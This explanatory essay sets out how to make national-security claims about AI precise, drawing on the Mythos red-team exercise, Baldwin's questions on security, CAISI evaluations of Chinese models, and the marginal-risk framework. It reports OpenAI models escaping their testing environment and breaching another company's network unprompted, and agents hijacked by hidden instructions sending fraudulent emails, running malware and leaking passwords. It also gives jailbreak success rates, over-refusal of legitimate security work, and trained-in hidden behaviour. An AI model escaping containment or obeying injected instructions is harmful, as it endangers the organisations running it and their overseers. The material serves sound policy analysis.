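# How to specify and test claims about AI and national security

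## What a national-security claim about AI must say to support a policy

A national-security claim about artificial intelligence (AI) is a statement that some AI system or development makes a state safer or less safe, which the speaker offers as a reason for a policy. Governments, companies and their critics often defend policies this way, including limits on chip exports, rules about who may use a model, compulsory tests before release, and larger budgets for military AI. Some of these claims are warnings, and others are promises of an advantage over rivals. Many speakers leave out which system they have in mind, what it can do, who would use it and for what task, so a listener cannot tell which policy the claim supports, if any.

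A remark by US senator Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, shows how this happens. On June 11, 2026, at the Senate Banking Committee's hearing *AI and the American Dream* (2026), Warner discussed Mythos, a model that the AI company Anthropic had released to only a few users because it feared cyberattacks. He said the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems", and did so "not in weeks but in hours". Warner attributed this account to General Joshua Rudd, who leads the military's Cyber Command and the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency.

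Twelve days later an unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a narrower account. *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) reported that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had run a testing exercise together under Project Glasswing, an Anthropic programme with other companies to secure critical software. The official said that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) called the test a red-team exercise, in which an organisation probes its own defences, and noted that nobody had claimed a compromise of any real system.

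Neither account is first-hand. Warner was relaying a general's words, the official was anonymous, and the NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. The official's version is more specific, and it is compatible with Warner's if "broke into" loosely meant "found ways into".

### The readings of one sentence

Almost every phrase in Warner's sentence has more than one possible meaning. "Broke into" could mean finding a flaw or using it to take control. "Almost all of our classified systems" could refer to every classified network the United States has, or only to those in the exercise. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* attributed to Warner the narrower claim that the model had penetrated nearly every system the testers tried it on, and added that nobody had disclosed which systems those were. "Not in weeks but in hours" is a comparison, presumably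 with human testers working without Mythos, but Warner did not say so. The table pairs the main readings with the policy each would support.

| What the sentence may have meant | Policy it would support |
|---|---|
| An intruder used Mythos to enter working classified networks. | Respond to a breach: isolate the networks, trace what the intruder took, suspend access to the model. |
| Government testers began outside the networks and used Mythos to take control within hours. | Keep the model from hostile users while agencies rebuild their outer defences. |
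| Testers who already had access to the networks used Mythos to get further, faster. | Limit what any single account can reach, and watch for insiders. |
| Mythos listed flaws within hours, and nobody had yet exploited them. | Repair the flaws, and give more government defenders the model. |
| Mythos found flaws that other available models would also have found. | Repair the flaws; a restriction on Mythos alone would achieve little. |
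| Mythos has a dangerous skill, and the next company to build such a model may not offer it for testing. | Require tests of every frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date) before release. |

The official's account rules out the intruder. It also removes the main support for the claim that testers took control within hours, though they may have exploited the flaws later. It doesn't show whether other models could have done the same work. Finley reported that more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives wrote to the government that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into attacks but "not uniquely good". Many of the signatories said they regularly used other models for security audits, which gives their view some weight, although the letter also asked the government to restore access to a product.

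Warner seems to have wanted compulsory testing. Virtual Uncle's *The NSA Didn't Say Mythos Hacked America*, a post on a small blog, gives a longer version of his remark, in which he was thankful that the developer was Anthropic and warned against relying on voluntary testing when a less ethical chief executive might be in charge. If that wording is accurate, the official's correction does little to weaken Warner's argument. The case for compulsory testing requires that a commercial model can acquire a skill of this kind and that some future developer might not volunteer such a model for inspection. Both could be true even if Mythos had exploited nothing. The case for an emergency restriction, however, depends heavily on how quickly a hostile user could go from finding a flaw to using it, and the official declined to say that any such speed had been shown.

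### Why the words "national security" settle little

The political scientist Arnold Wolfers warned in *"National Security" as an Ambiguous Symbol* (1952) that when a phrase like "national security" becomes popular, it may allow everyone to give a favoured policy "an attractive and possibly deceptive name". One example was the debate at the time over the St. Lawrence Seaway, a shipping route between the Atlantic and the Great Lakes. The Seaway was primarily an economic project, but its defenders dwelt on its value for military defence in wartime, while some opponents stressed that an enemy could attack it. Both points could be true, and appealing to security did not help to choose between the two sides.

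Wolfers thought the term "national security" had some meaning. When people complain that their government neglects national security, listeners understand that they usually mean it underrates dangers from abroad. But the term leaves open most of what a policymaker has to decide. Security comes in degrees, and a call for more of it leaves the amount unspecified. It also has an objective side, the absence of threats to what a nation already has, and a subjective side, the absence of fear. A nation can badly overestimate or underestimate the threats it faces.

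The goal of national security also leaves the choice of means open. After the First World War, France pursued it through lasting military superiority over Germany, whereas President Wilson placed more hope in treating Germany fairly, so that it would have less reason to attack again. A defensive build-up can even fail to make a state safer, because its neighbours may mistake it for preparation for an attack and take countermeasures that cancel the gain. Wolfers concluded that advice to follow the national security interest is meaningful only when the adviser specifies how much security to seek, and by what means, in the situation at hand.

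Forty-five years later another political scientist, David Baldwin, developed this conclusion into a list of questions in *The concept of security* (1997). He first redefined security as "a low probability of damage to acquired values", meaning the things that a person or state already has and wants to keep. The new wording matters for the choice of policy because it covers measures that limit damage as well as those, like deterrence, that make an attack less likely. A building code, for example, reduces the damage from an earthquake without preventing the earthquake. Repairs to a classified network also protect its contents whether or not anyone attacks, and a speaker who thinks only of threats can easily overlook them.

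Baldwin then asked seven questions, and Warner's sentence leaves most of them open:

1. Security for whom? The answer may be an individual, a state or the whole international system. Warner said "our", which presumably meant the US government. A restriction on Mythos would also affect companies that use it to defend themselves, and their security might fall as the government's rose.
2. Security for which values? Political independence and territory are the traditional ones, and the former US defense secretary Harold Brown added reasonable economic relations with the rest of the world. For a classified network the value could be the secrecy of its contents, or the ability of commanders to keep using it during a war.
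3. How much security? One American general, Jacob Devers, held that a half-secure nation is not secure at all. Baldwin replied that absolute security is unattainable, so someone always has to decide how much is enough. Few large networks are free of flaws, and the discovery of some flaws is therefore a weak argument until the speaker says how many, and how serious.
4. From what threats? During the Cold War, speakers who invoked "the Communist threat" often failed to say whether they meant ideas, economic pressure or armies, and this got in the way of any rational debate about its size. Foreign spies, criminal gangs and a model that acts without instructions are likewise separate threats to a network.
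5. By what means? Many quite different policies can serve the same goal, and scholars who define the whole field by the use of military force tilt the discussion towards military solutions.
6. At what cost? Whatever a state spends on security it could have spent on something else, and the cost includes freedoms and opportunities as well as money.
7. In what period? A fence and a guard dog may protect a household from its neighbours this year, while friendship with them may be the better policy over twenty.

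Baldwin did not ask people to answer all seven questions every time they use the word "security". For most purposes it is enough to say how much security is at stake, for which values of which actors, and against which threats. Comparing policies also requires specifying the means, the costs and the period. A national-security claim is by definition a reason for a policy, so its defender must specify those three as well.

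Baldwin also explained that navies that want frigates and educators who want scholarships both present their causes as security issues because the label asserts importance. But if security is important by definition, it can't be weighed against other goals. Baldwin preferred to value security at the margin, as economists value other goods: a glass of water is worth a great deal to someone stranded in a desert and nothing to someone drowning in a lake. A national-security claim can therefore be true and still concern an effect too minor to justify the expense of dealing with it.

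Some scholars, including Barry Buzan, have objected that security is an "essentially contested concept", so tied to people's values that no argument could produce agreement on its meaning. Baldwin doubted that the description fits, and added that even if a concept is contested, people should still specify what they mean by it. The objection is even weaker against a demand for precision about AI, because two people who disagree about what a state ought to protect can agree on whether Mythos exploited a flaw and how long it took.

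### The form of the argument

For claims about AI, the questions of Wolfers and Baldwin fit into an argument with three premises:

> System S gives actor A capability C beyond the baseline.
>
> Capability C changes the outcome of mission M by some amount, with some likelihood, by some date.
>
> Policy P reduces that change at an acceptable cost.

If all three premises hold, there is a reason to adopt P. Each premise needs its own evidence, because evidence for one often doesn't support the next. For example, a test can show that a model finds flaws quickly without showing that any hostile service could get the model.

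A precise claim has four parts: the system, the capability, the actor and the mission. The system is a specific version of an AI model or product, together with its tools and safeguards. The capability is something the system does or enables its user to do, described in terms that a test could check, such as "finds exploitable flaws in network software" rather than "is extremely powerful". The actor is usually the state, group or person who would use the capability, but it can also be the AI system itself. For example, Senator Mark R. Warner and four other senators wrote in a letter that OpenAI models escaped their testing environment in July 2026 and compromised another company's network without being instructed to (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). The mission is a military, intelligence or criminal task with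 a target, conditions and a measure of success, such as copying files from a given network without detection.

The baseline is what the actor could already do without the AI system, by hand, with older software or with another model. The uplift is the improvement over that baseline. The cybersecurity experts who called Mythos "not uniquely good" were making a point about the baseline. If an attacker can get similar help elsewhere, Mythos adds little, however impressive it looks on its own.

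By this standard, Warner's sentence is least specific about the actor. The people who used Mythos in the exercise were on the government's side, and Warner did not mention the adversaries a restriction would be meant to stop. A foreign intelligence service would probably start with less knowledge of the networks than the American testers had, and it would need access to a model that Anthropic had kept from the public. Warner also did not name a mission. Entering a network is a step towards stealing its contents or disabling it, and either task could fail at a later step.

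Some simple arithmetic shows how the premises depend on one another. Let *p* be the probability that the actor uses the capability in the mission by the stated date, *D* the damage this would cause beyond the baseline, *r* the share of the expected damage that the policy prevents, and *K* the policy's cost, including any harm to defenders who lose the use of the system. The policy is worth adopting only if

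*p* × *D* × *r* > *K*.

Suppose the added damage would be $2 billion, the probability is 10 percent, and the policy prevents half of the expected damage. The benefit is then $100 million, so a policy that costs $60 million passes. If other models would let the same attacker do nine-tenths of that damage anyway, the damage beyond the baseline drops to $200 million and the benefit to $10 million. The same policy then fails, although nothing about the restricted model has changed.

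Such figures are seldom available in real cases, and lives and state secrets have no agreed monetary value. The inequality is also only a minimum condition, because another policy might achieve the same benefit with fewer drawbacks. It is mainly useful for finding gaps in a claim. The three quantities on the left are multiplied, so if one is near zero, the benefit is small however large the others are. If the speaker has given no idea of one of them, nobody can tell whether the policy's benefit outweighs its drawbacks.

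Claims of advantage take the same form as claims of threat, except that the actor is the speaker's own state or an ally, the capability improves the outcome of its mission, and the policy (a subsidy, a purchase, a lighter rule) preserves or enlarges that improvement. They deserve the same questions. For instance, the senators warned in their letter that unpredictable restrictions on American models would push customers towards Chinese ones and so expose them to espionage and theft. They named a state and several harms, and offered one concrete case: the company breached by OpenAI's models used a Chinese model to investigate because American models refused too much of the work. They did not say which Chinese models would carry out the espionage, against which customers, or how many customers would switch. The letter therefore supports a call for clearer rules better than it supports any estimate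 of the harm unclear rules have done.

### Underspecified, false, uncertain and secret

A claim is underspecified when it is open to several readings that would support different policies. An omission does no harm if every way of filling it in leads to the same policy, so how much precision a claim needs depends on the policy it has to support. For example, someone who uses the Mythos exercise to argue for better repair of government networks need not say whether the testers began inside or outside them, because the flaws need repair either way. But that detail matters to an argument for keeping the model from foreigners, because an attacker abroad may be unable to reach the testers' starting point.

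An underspecified claim is not yet true or false, because there is no single statement to compare with the facts. A false claim has a definite meaning that the facts contradict. For example, "An outside intruder used Mythos to breach the NSA in June" is definite and, on the official's account, false. An uncertain claim is also definite, but the available evidence does not settle it. For example, possibly nobody knows whether a foreign service with Mythos, but without inside knowledge, could have found the same flaws. A secret claim is one for which the speaker has evidence but cannot publish it. For example, somebody has the list of systems that Mythos examined, but the list is presumably secret.

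Uncertainty, secrecy and underspecification call for different responses. More testing helps with uncertainty, but it doesn't help with an underspecified claim because nobody knows which test to run. Secrecy calls for a reviewer with the right clearance. Underspecification is usually the easiest to fix, by asking the speaker what they meant, and speakers can often answer without revealing anything sensitive. For example, an official could say that a model, starting from outside the network, exploited flaws within a day in most of the networks testers tried it on, without identifying the networks or the flaws.

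The senators relied on the same separation in their letter, since the standards could be public even where the findings about a particular model were not. They were responding to the administration's order of June 12, 2026, which restricted Anthropic's models, citing a security concern that the government did not disclose at the time. They asked what standards the administration uses to decide that a model is a national-security risk, and requested an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary. They also asked how officials would distinguish isolated jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards), flaws that a developer can fix, and capabilities that create an unacceptable risk.

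This standard applies to the case for a policy rather than to a passing remark at a hearing. People don't state all their premises when they speak, and Warner had only a few seconds. Whoever builds the case can supply what his remark lacked. The problem arises when a legislator or an agency treats the remark itself as the evidence.

### A working procedure

The steps below apply to a warning and to a promise of advantage alike.

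1. Quote the claim. Write down the speaker's exact words, the date, and how the speaker knows. Paraphrase changed the Mythos story within days: Virtual Uncle described social-media posts that announced an NSA confirmation, which did not exist, and others that inserted the word "test", which Warner had not used. The first error made the claim look better supported than it was, and the second changed its meaning.

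2. Mark the empty parts. It helps to rewrite the claim with its gaps showing. Warner's becomes: Mythos (which version?), in the hands of (whom?), can (find or exploit?) flaws in (which?) networks, in hours where (whom?) would need weeks, and this would let (which adversary?) accomplish (what?) by (when?).

3. Write out the readings. Fill the gaps in each plausible way and put beside each version the policy that it would support. Versions that lead to the same policy can be merged. The list should include the reading that the speaker most probably intended, even when a more extreme one would be easier to refute.

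4. Choose a test for each reading. The logs of the exercise would show whether Mythos exploited flaws or only listed them; that is a matter for an evaluation, a test of what a model can do under stated conditions. The comparison of hours with weeks calls for an uplift trial, in which some testers have the model, others do not, and both groups attempt the same task. Evidence about the adversary has to come from elsewhere, for example from what is known of its access to the model and its past operations. Where the claim concerns a military operation, a campaign analysis can turn stated assumptions into an estimated outcome. If the evidence is classified, the choice of test can still be public, and a cleared reviewer can carry it out.

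5. Check the policy. Take the readings that survive and ask whether the proposed measure acts on what they describe. The senators listed restrictions on a model's development, release, export, use by foreign nationals, use by customers and continued deployment, and a finding that justifies one of these may not justify the next. Then compare the measure with the obvious alternatives. A repaired flaw is closed to every attacker, whichever model they use, while a restriction on Mythos stops only those who would have used Mythos. Someone who defends the restriction on the strength of Warner's sentence therefore has to argue that the repairs will take longer than adversaries need to obtain a model as good.

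## Naming the AI system

Warner's sentence named a product, but many national-security claims name only "AI", "military AI" or "Chinese AI", and those labels cover systems that have little in common. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) surveyed the systems that armed forces use or are developing, and concluded that AI is a class of technologies rather than a single one. They used a comparison from the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who likens AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine rather than to railways or aeroplanes. On that view, the question of whether AI is acceptable in an army can be answered only for a particular system doing a particular job.

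### What "military AI" includes

The survey starts with software that helps people decide. Some of it processes intelligence. MetaConstellation, from the American company Palantir, combines satellite images, radar and social-media posts to pick out vehicles or buildings. Clearview AI sells face recognition, and Primer sells software that translates and summarises intercepted Russian speech. Other software recommends targets. According to journalists who interviewed Israeli intelligence analysts, Israel's Lavender system uses people's phone calls, online contacts and changes of address to score them as possible threats, and ranks them for possible attack.

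Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without human input at the time. Some are autonomous only briefly, such as a Ukrainian module that lets a drone finish its approach after jamming cuts the link to its pilot. At the other extreme, the German company Helsing let its Centaur software fly a Gripen fighter against a piloted one, with a human on board to supervise. Other systems handle logistics and mission support. The US Air Force uses a program called PANDA to predict maintenance problems, and Airbus has demonstrated automatic refuelling of drones in flight. Others do office work, such as GAMECHANGER, which searches the US Defense Department's policy documents.

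A risk in one of these systems may not exist in another, even within the same group. Face recognition systems such as Clearview's can produce false matches, and may produce more of them for some ethnic groups. That risk hardly applies to Primer's software, which doesn't analyze faces, but the software could flag a harmless local expression as suspicious if its developers trained it on too little local speech. Testing Clearview's system on a wider range of faces would not reduce that error.

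Lavender and GAMECHANGER differ more. An error in Lavender can put the wrong person on a list for killing, and officers may approve the list too readily because a computer produced it. GAMECHANGER mostly retrieves existing documents, and Wood and colleagues thought that this narrow use avoids many of the usual problems with language models. Requiring a human to investigate each recommendation independently makes sense for Lavender but would defeat the purpose of a search tool like GAMECHANGER. Promised advantages also differ between systems. If PANDA saves the Air Force money on repairs, that is a reason to buy more maintenance software, but it isn't evidence about whether Centaur would win an air battle.

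A claim that names the system still has to be tested. The makers of a South Korean anti-tank missile trained its targeting software on more than 800,000 images, according to Wood and colleagues, who calculated that these would make less than ten hours of film and asked whether that was enough. The conversion isn't very informative, since selected still images can vary far more than consecutive frames of a film. Only trials of the missile could show how often it picks the wrong target.

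### What to name in a general-purpose model

Clearview's product does roughly one thing, but a general-purpose model can write code, translate or search for software flaws, and its behaviour depends on how it is set up. Anyone making a claim about such a model should therefore specify its version, tools and safeguards, as well as who hosts it and who has access.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recorded most of these details when it tested a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) identifies the version tested by more than its name. CAISI ran a compressed copy because Z.ai seems to serve that copy to its own users. It then reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores to check that compression had not made the model noticeably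 worse.

Developers train a model to refuse some requests, and they may also add separate filters as a second safeguard. CAISI tested the capabilities of American models without these filters, so their hacking scores describe versions the public cannot use. It turned the filters back on to measure refusals. GLM-5.2, which had no separate filters in either test, refused most openly malicious questions about hacking but never refused on ten tasks where it had to build an attack step by step with software tools. Saying only that GLM-5.2 "has safeguards" or "has no safeguards" leaves out one of these two results.

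A model's score also depends on its tools, budget and prompt. On ExploitBench, a test built on 41 recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, CAISI allowed each model 300 messages per task to turn a known flaw into a working attack. GLM-5.2 scored about 21 percent in this report and 24 percent in another government assessment two weeks later, presumably because the set-ups differed. Its mathematics scores fell by 5 to 10 percent when the prompt left out a format that Z.ai recommended.

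The host is whoever operates the computers that run the model, and the users may be anyone or a selected group. Anthropic hosts Mythos and decides who may use it. Anyone can download the trained parameters (weights) of an open-weight model and become its host.

### "Chinese AI models are a security risk"

Claims about DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, often conflate several of these set-ups. *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), by the House Select Committee on China, says in one sentence at the start that DeepSeek's app sends data back to China, that it makes its users less secure, and that the underlying model censors information. Data collection depends on who operates the app, but censorship may be in the model itself, wherever it runs. The table separates the ways someone can use DeepSeek.

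| Form | Where the user's data goes | Who can alter the model | Restriction that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's phone app | To DeepSeek, and so within reach of the Chinese state | DeepSeek, at any time | Keep the app off official phones, or out of app stores if the public is at risk too |
| DeepSeek's hosted service, which other companies' software calls over the internet | To DeepSeek, including any customer records in the request | DeepSeek, at any time | Forbid companies and agencies to send it sensitive data |
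| DeepSeek's weights on another company's servers | To that company | That company | Set rules for the host on location, storage and disclosure of the model's origin |
| DeepSeek's weights on the user's own machines | Nowhere, unless the surrounding software sends it out | The user; DeepSeek cannot reach the copy | Test the model, limit its network access and permissions, and record its origin |

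People know when they have installed an app, but they usually don't know which model a bank or a pharmacy uses to write its messages. A ban on the app would not affect that use. Downloaded weights are a file of numbers and cannot send anything to Beijing by themselves. But if the user connects the model to email and the internet, an attacker anywhere in the world may manipulate the model into passing on data.

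Keeping the model on a closed network prevents such leaks, but it does not correct slanted answers or remove hidden behaviour that the developer trained into the weights. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the select committee in November, warned that ordinary tests may miss such differences. They compared Chinese models with the Huawei equipment that Congress later paid $5 billion to remove from American networks, and argued that models are harder to trace because a company can download one, adapt it and sell it under a new name. This difficulty is a good reason to keep records of which models are in use, but it is weaker support for the claim that Beijing controls what those copies do, since nobody in China can change them after the download.

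Another reading of the claim, which has little to do with American users, is that criminals and spies will use Chinese models to carry out attacks. The House committees cited public reports that whoever breached several large South Korean financial institutions in the autumn of 2026 had used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. Forbidding American companies to use DeepSeek would not have stopped that attacker. The developer can do little after release either. In Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai acknowledged that it would have no control over how people modified or used GLM-5.3 once the weights were public. A government can restrict weights effectively only before their release, and for these models that government is China's. Lawfare's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* reported that Beijing was apparently considering export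 limits that would cover them. For models already in circulation, it is more useful to repair vulnerable systems and improve defences.

The remaining interpretation concerns how the developers built their models. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), three US agencies accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a model on a more advanced model's answers. If the complaint is about distillation, the appropriate responses are tighter control of accounts at American AI companies and penalties for the firms responsible. Distillation alone does not make a model more dangerous to its user.

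Remler (2026) argued in *Test, Standardize, Restrict* that neither banning advanced Chinese models nor ignoring their risks would serve American interests. One reason to agree is that a ban on every form in the table would also stop uses in which no data leaves the building, as well as defensive work such as Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 to investigate the July breach.

### What CAISI measured

The best public evidence about these models comes from CAISI, which published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three versions (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reported that CAISI had run the weights on its own machines. The findings therefore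 apply most directly to downloaded weights, and fairly well to weights that another company hosts unchanged, but they don't show where the app sends data.

One test measured agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads while working for someone else. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek version, were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow such instructions. In a simulated office, the hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malware and gave away passwords, all of which would endanger a company that deployed them. R1-0528 was also easier to jailbreak, which endangers the people a user wants to harm. With a common jailbreak, it complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

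Some people took these results as evidence about a whole country. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", though CAISI had tested models from one company. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quoted a reaction that "PRC models are easier to subvert". The following July, CAISI tried 31 public hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, and none worked. When an automated system tailored attacks to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted them better than the other open-weight models but worse than the closed American ones. So a buyer who wants protection from hijacking has a reason to avoid R1-0528 and some reason to prefer a closed American model to GLM-5.2, but no reason to treat all Chinese models as equally weak.

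How much propaganda a model repeats depends on the language it is tested in as well as its version. In 2025 the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models. Ticong reports rates for V3.1 of 5 percent in English and 12 percent in Chinese, against 2 to 3 percent for the American models. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, its answers agreed with about 26 percent of party talking points in Chinese and 7 percent in English. CAISI had changed the questions between the two tests, so the two sets of figures are not comparable. Because these tendencies are in the weights, moving a model to an American server would not remove them.

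Cost matters to security only indirectly, through dependence on a cheap supplier, and the first cost comparison soon went out of date. In 2025, GPT-5-mini did the same work as DeepSeek's best model for 35 percent less. By May 2026, CAISI (2026) had found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than its closest American counterpart, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI also estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier in overall ability, although the tests DeepSeek chose implied a gap of about two months.

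Results on tests of hacking ability have changed fastest. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed as well as an American model from February. In July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment with Britain's AI Security Institute, found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2. But in 41 ExploitBench tasks, Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage of an attack, which is running code of its choice on the target. The best American models reached that stage in 20 of them. In a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of an attack, and it completed all 32 in one attempt out of ten. That network had no active defenders, so the result applies to small, weakly protected organisations.

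Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks without human help, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which sells competing closed models. But CAISI had also called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, so at least the finding about its ability doesn't depend on a competitor's claim alone.

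Lutnick saw DeepSeek as dangerous because it was weak, while a year later the House committees were more alarmed by how strong Chinese models were. Both can be right, because a weak model endangers the people who rely on it and a strong one endangers the people its users attack. But the first danger calls for advice to buyers and the second for better defences, and calling both a "security risk" obscures that difference.

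CAISI tested GLM-5.2 without querying Z.ai's own service or any other company's, and it warned that results on those services might differ, especially on security and safeguards. Its results therefore may not apply to a company that sends its requests to Z.ai.

### Whether fine distinctions will last

Wood and colleagues' advice to speak of language models, computer vision and so on, instead of "AI", will probably become dated, because there is good evidence that general-purpose models are taking over work that once needed specialised software. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reported that Z.ai described GLM-5.3 as a coding model with "emergent cyber capabilities". A regulation that covered only "hacking models" might have missed it. GAMECHANGER already uses a language model, and Wood and colleagues conceded that a system of another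 kind may contain one for some of its functions.

The trend makes the details of deployment more important, though. If an army uses the same model to search its regulations and to recommend targets, the two systems still differ in the data they receive, the tools they control and the people who check their output. A claim that names those details, with a version and a date, remains clear after the next release, but somebody has to repeat the test to find out whether it's still true.

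### When a claim about a whole class is legitimate

A claim should cover a whole class of systems if every member shares the feature that causes the risk, since nobody then needs to test the members one by one. CAISI pointed out that whoever hosts an open-weight model can get around its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist jailbreaks. This is true of both DeepSeek's models and OpenAI's gpt-oss, so a claim about this risk should name "open-weight models", not "Chinese models". A rule that singled out the Chinese ones would need a further reason, such as their greater ability. By contrast, every service that a company runs from China puts its users' data within reach of the Chinese authorities, however good or bad the model is, so a rule for sensitive data can cover all such services.

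A claim about a class of AI systems can also rest on measurement. UK AISI estimated that the leading open-weight models trailed the closed frontier in hacking by 4 to 7 months as of GLM-5.2, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. This estimate describes a group whose members change, so it suits a policy that concerns the whole group, such as a deadline for repairing government software. It would be poor evidence for banning a particular model, which may be well behind the leaders.

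Sometimes the system's original name is unknown. A company that buys software containing a renamed model may be unable to find out whether the model began as DeepSeek, which makes a rule about Chinese models hard to obey. The company can still treat models of unknown origin as a class and give them no passwords or open internet connection until someone has tested them.

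## Measuring what the system adds to existing means

CAISI's scores measure how each model performed under test conditions. Most warnings about misuse concern uplift, which is how much a model adds to what people can already do, and a high score does not guarantee it. A model that explains a dangerous procedure perfectly may add nothing if a library book explains it too. Uplift may be large even with a weaker model if it gets beginners past the step where most of them give up.

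Suppose an actor would complete a mission with probability *p*₀ using existing means, and with probability *p*₁ using the AI system as well. The uplift is *p*₁ − *p*₀. An expert who already succeeds nine times in ten can gain at most ten percentage points from any model. A beginner could gain more, but only if the model supplies what the beginner lacks, which may be equipment or practical skill rather than information. This difference usually matters more for policy than the ratio *p*₁/*p*₀. A model that raises a beginner's chance of success from 0.1 to 0.4 percent quadruples it, but if a thousand beginners tried, only about three more would succeed. How much those extra successes matter depends on the mission.

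A system can also save time and money without making success more likely. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen a clear increase in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to the NCSC, the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness and their tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked before, but they were faster and more persistent, and they operated at larger scale and lower cost. A test that measured only whether an attacker could break in would have recorded no uplift. But if each attempt costs a tenth as much, the same gang can afford ten times as many, so a baseline should include time and money as well as the rate of success. The finding also matters for policy, because if the weaknesses are old ones, ordinary repairs still work but organisations have less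 time to make them.

### The marginal-risk framework

In early 2024 several governments were considering whether to restrict open-weight models, and researchers disagreed sharply about how dangerous these were. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, thought that much of the disagreement came from missing baselines. They proposed to judge open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk of deliberate misuse that they add to what closed models and older technologies, such as web search, already make possible. Their analysis has six steps:

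1. Identify the threat. Name the kind of misuse, the people who would attempt it, their resources and their method.
2. Describe the existing risk. Say how common and how harmful this misuse is without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters or criminal laws, and how well they work.
4. Give evidence of marginal risk. A model that repeats what is on Wikipedia duplicates an existing risk. A model that anyone can adapt to make sexual images of a particular person adds to it.
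5. Estimate how easily defenders could respond to the added risk, including with AI of their own.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, for example about how fast models will improve.

They then scored seven earlier studies, one for each kind of misuse that people commonly associated with open models.

| Subject of the study | Threat | Existing risk | Existing defences | Marginal risk | Ease of defence | Assumptions |
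|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised email scams | full | part | none | none | part | none |
| Cyberattacks | part | none | part | none | part | none |
| Disinformation | full | part | none | none | part | full |
| Biological weapons | full | none | part | none | none | none |
| Voice-cloning scams | full | part | part | part | part | full |
| Sexual images made without consent | full | part | none | part | part | none |
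| Child sexual abuse material | full | full | full | full | full | full |

Four of the seven studies gave no evidence of marginal risk. The biological study, for instance, did not compare the model's help with what anyone could already find on the internet. Only the study of child abuse material completed every step. It found that under 1 percent of the material on the forums it examined was photorealistic and computer-generated, and it traced most of the computer-generated images to one family of open models.

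A low score doesn't mean that a study was wrong, because Kapoor and colleagues chose studies regardless of whether they set out to compare open models with anything else. But the scores do show that none of the six incomplete studies is enough on its own to prove that open models had increased the danger.

The team also applied the steps to the use of open models to find security flaws, and judged the marginal risk low. Attackers already had automated tools, defenders could use the same models to find and repair flaws first, and the team knew of no criminals who had used open models this way successfully. That last reason no longer holds, since the NCSC attributed the autumn's attacks partly to cheap and capable open models. The argument about defenders may still hold, but it depends on the team's stated assumption that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using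 them. Anyone who disputes the 2024 judgment today can therefore point to the step that has changed.

The idea of marginal risk caught on quickly, and by January 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a broad consensus that the risks of openness should be judged this way. It also raised the "boiling frog" problem. If regulators compare each model only with the one before it, every step can look harmless while the total risk keeps growing. For example, if they allow any release that adds less than one percentage point to a beginner's chance of success, ten releases that add half a point each would all pass, and together they would raise that chance by five points. The report concluded that regulators first need a stable limit on the risk they will tolerate.

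The baseline should also depend on the policy being considered. For a restriction on one model, such as Mythos, the baseline is the other models that would remain available. Someone deciding how much to spend on defence needs to compare today's attackers with those of a few years ago, because the defence has to withstand all the uplift accumulated since then.

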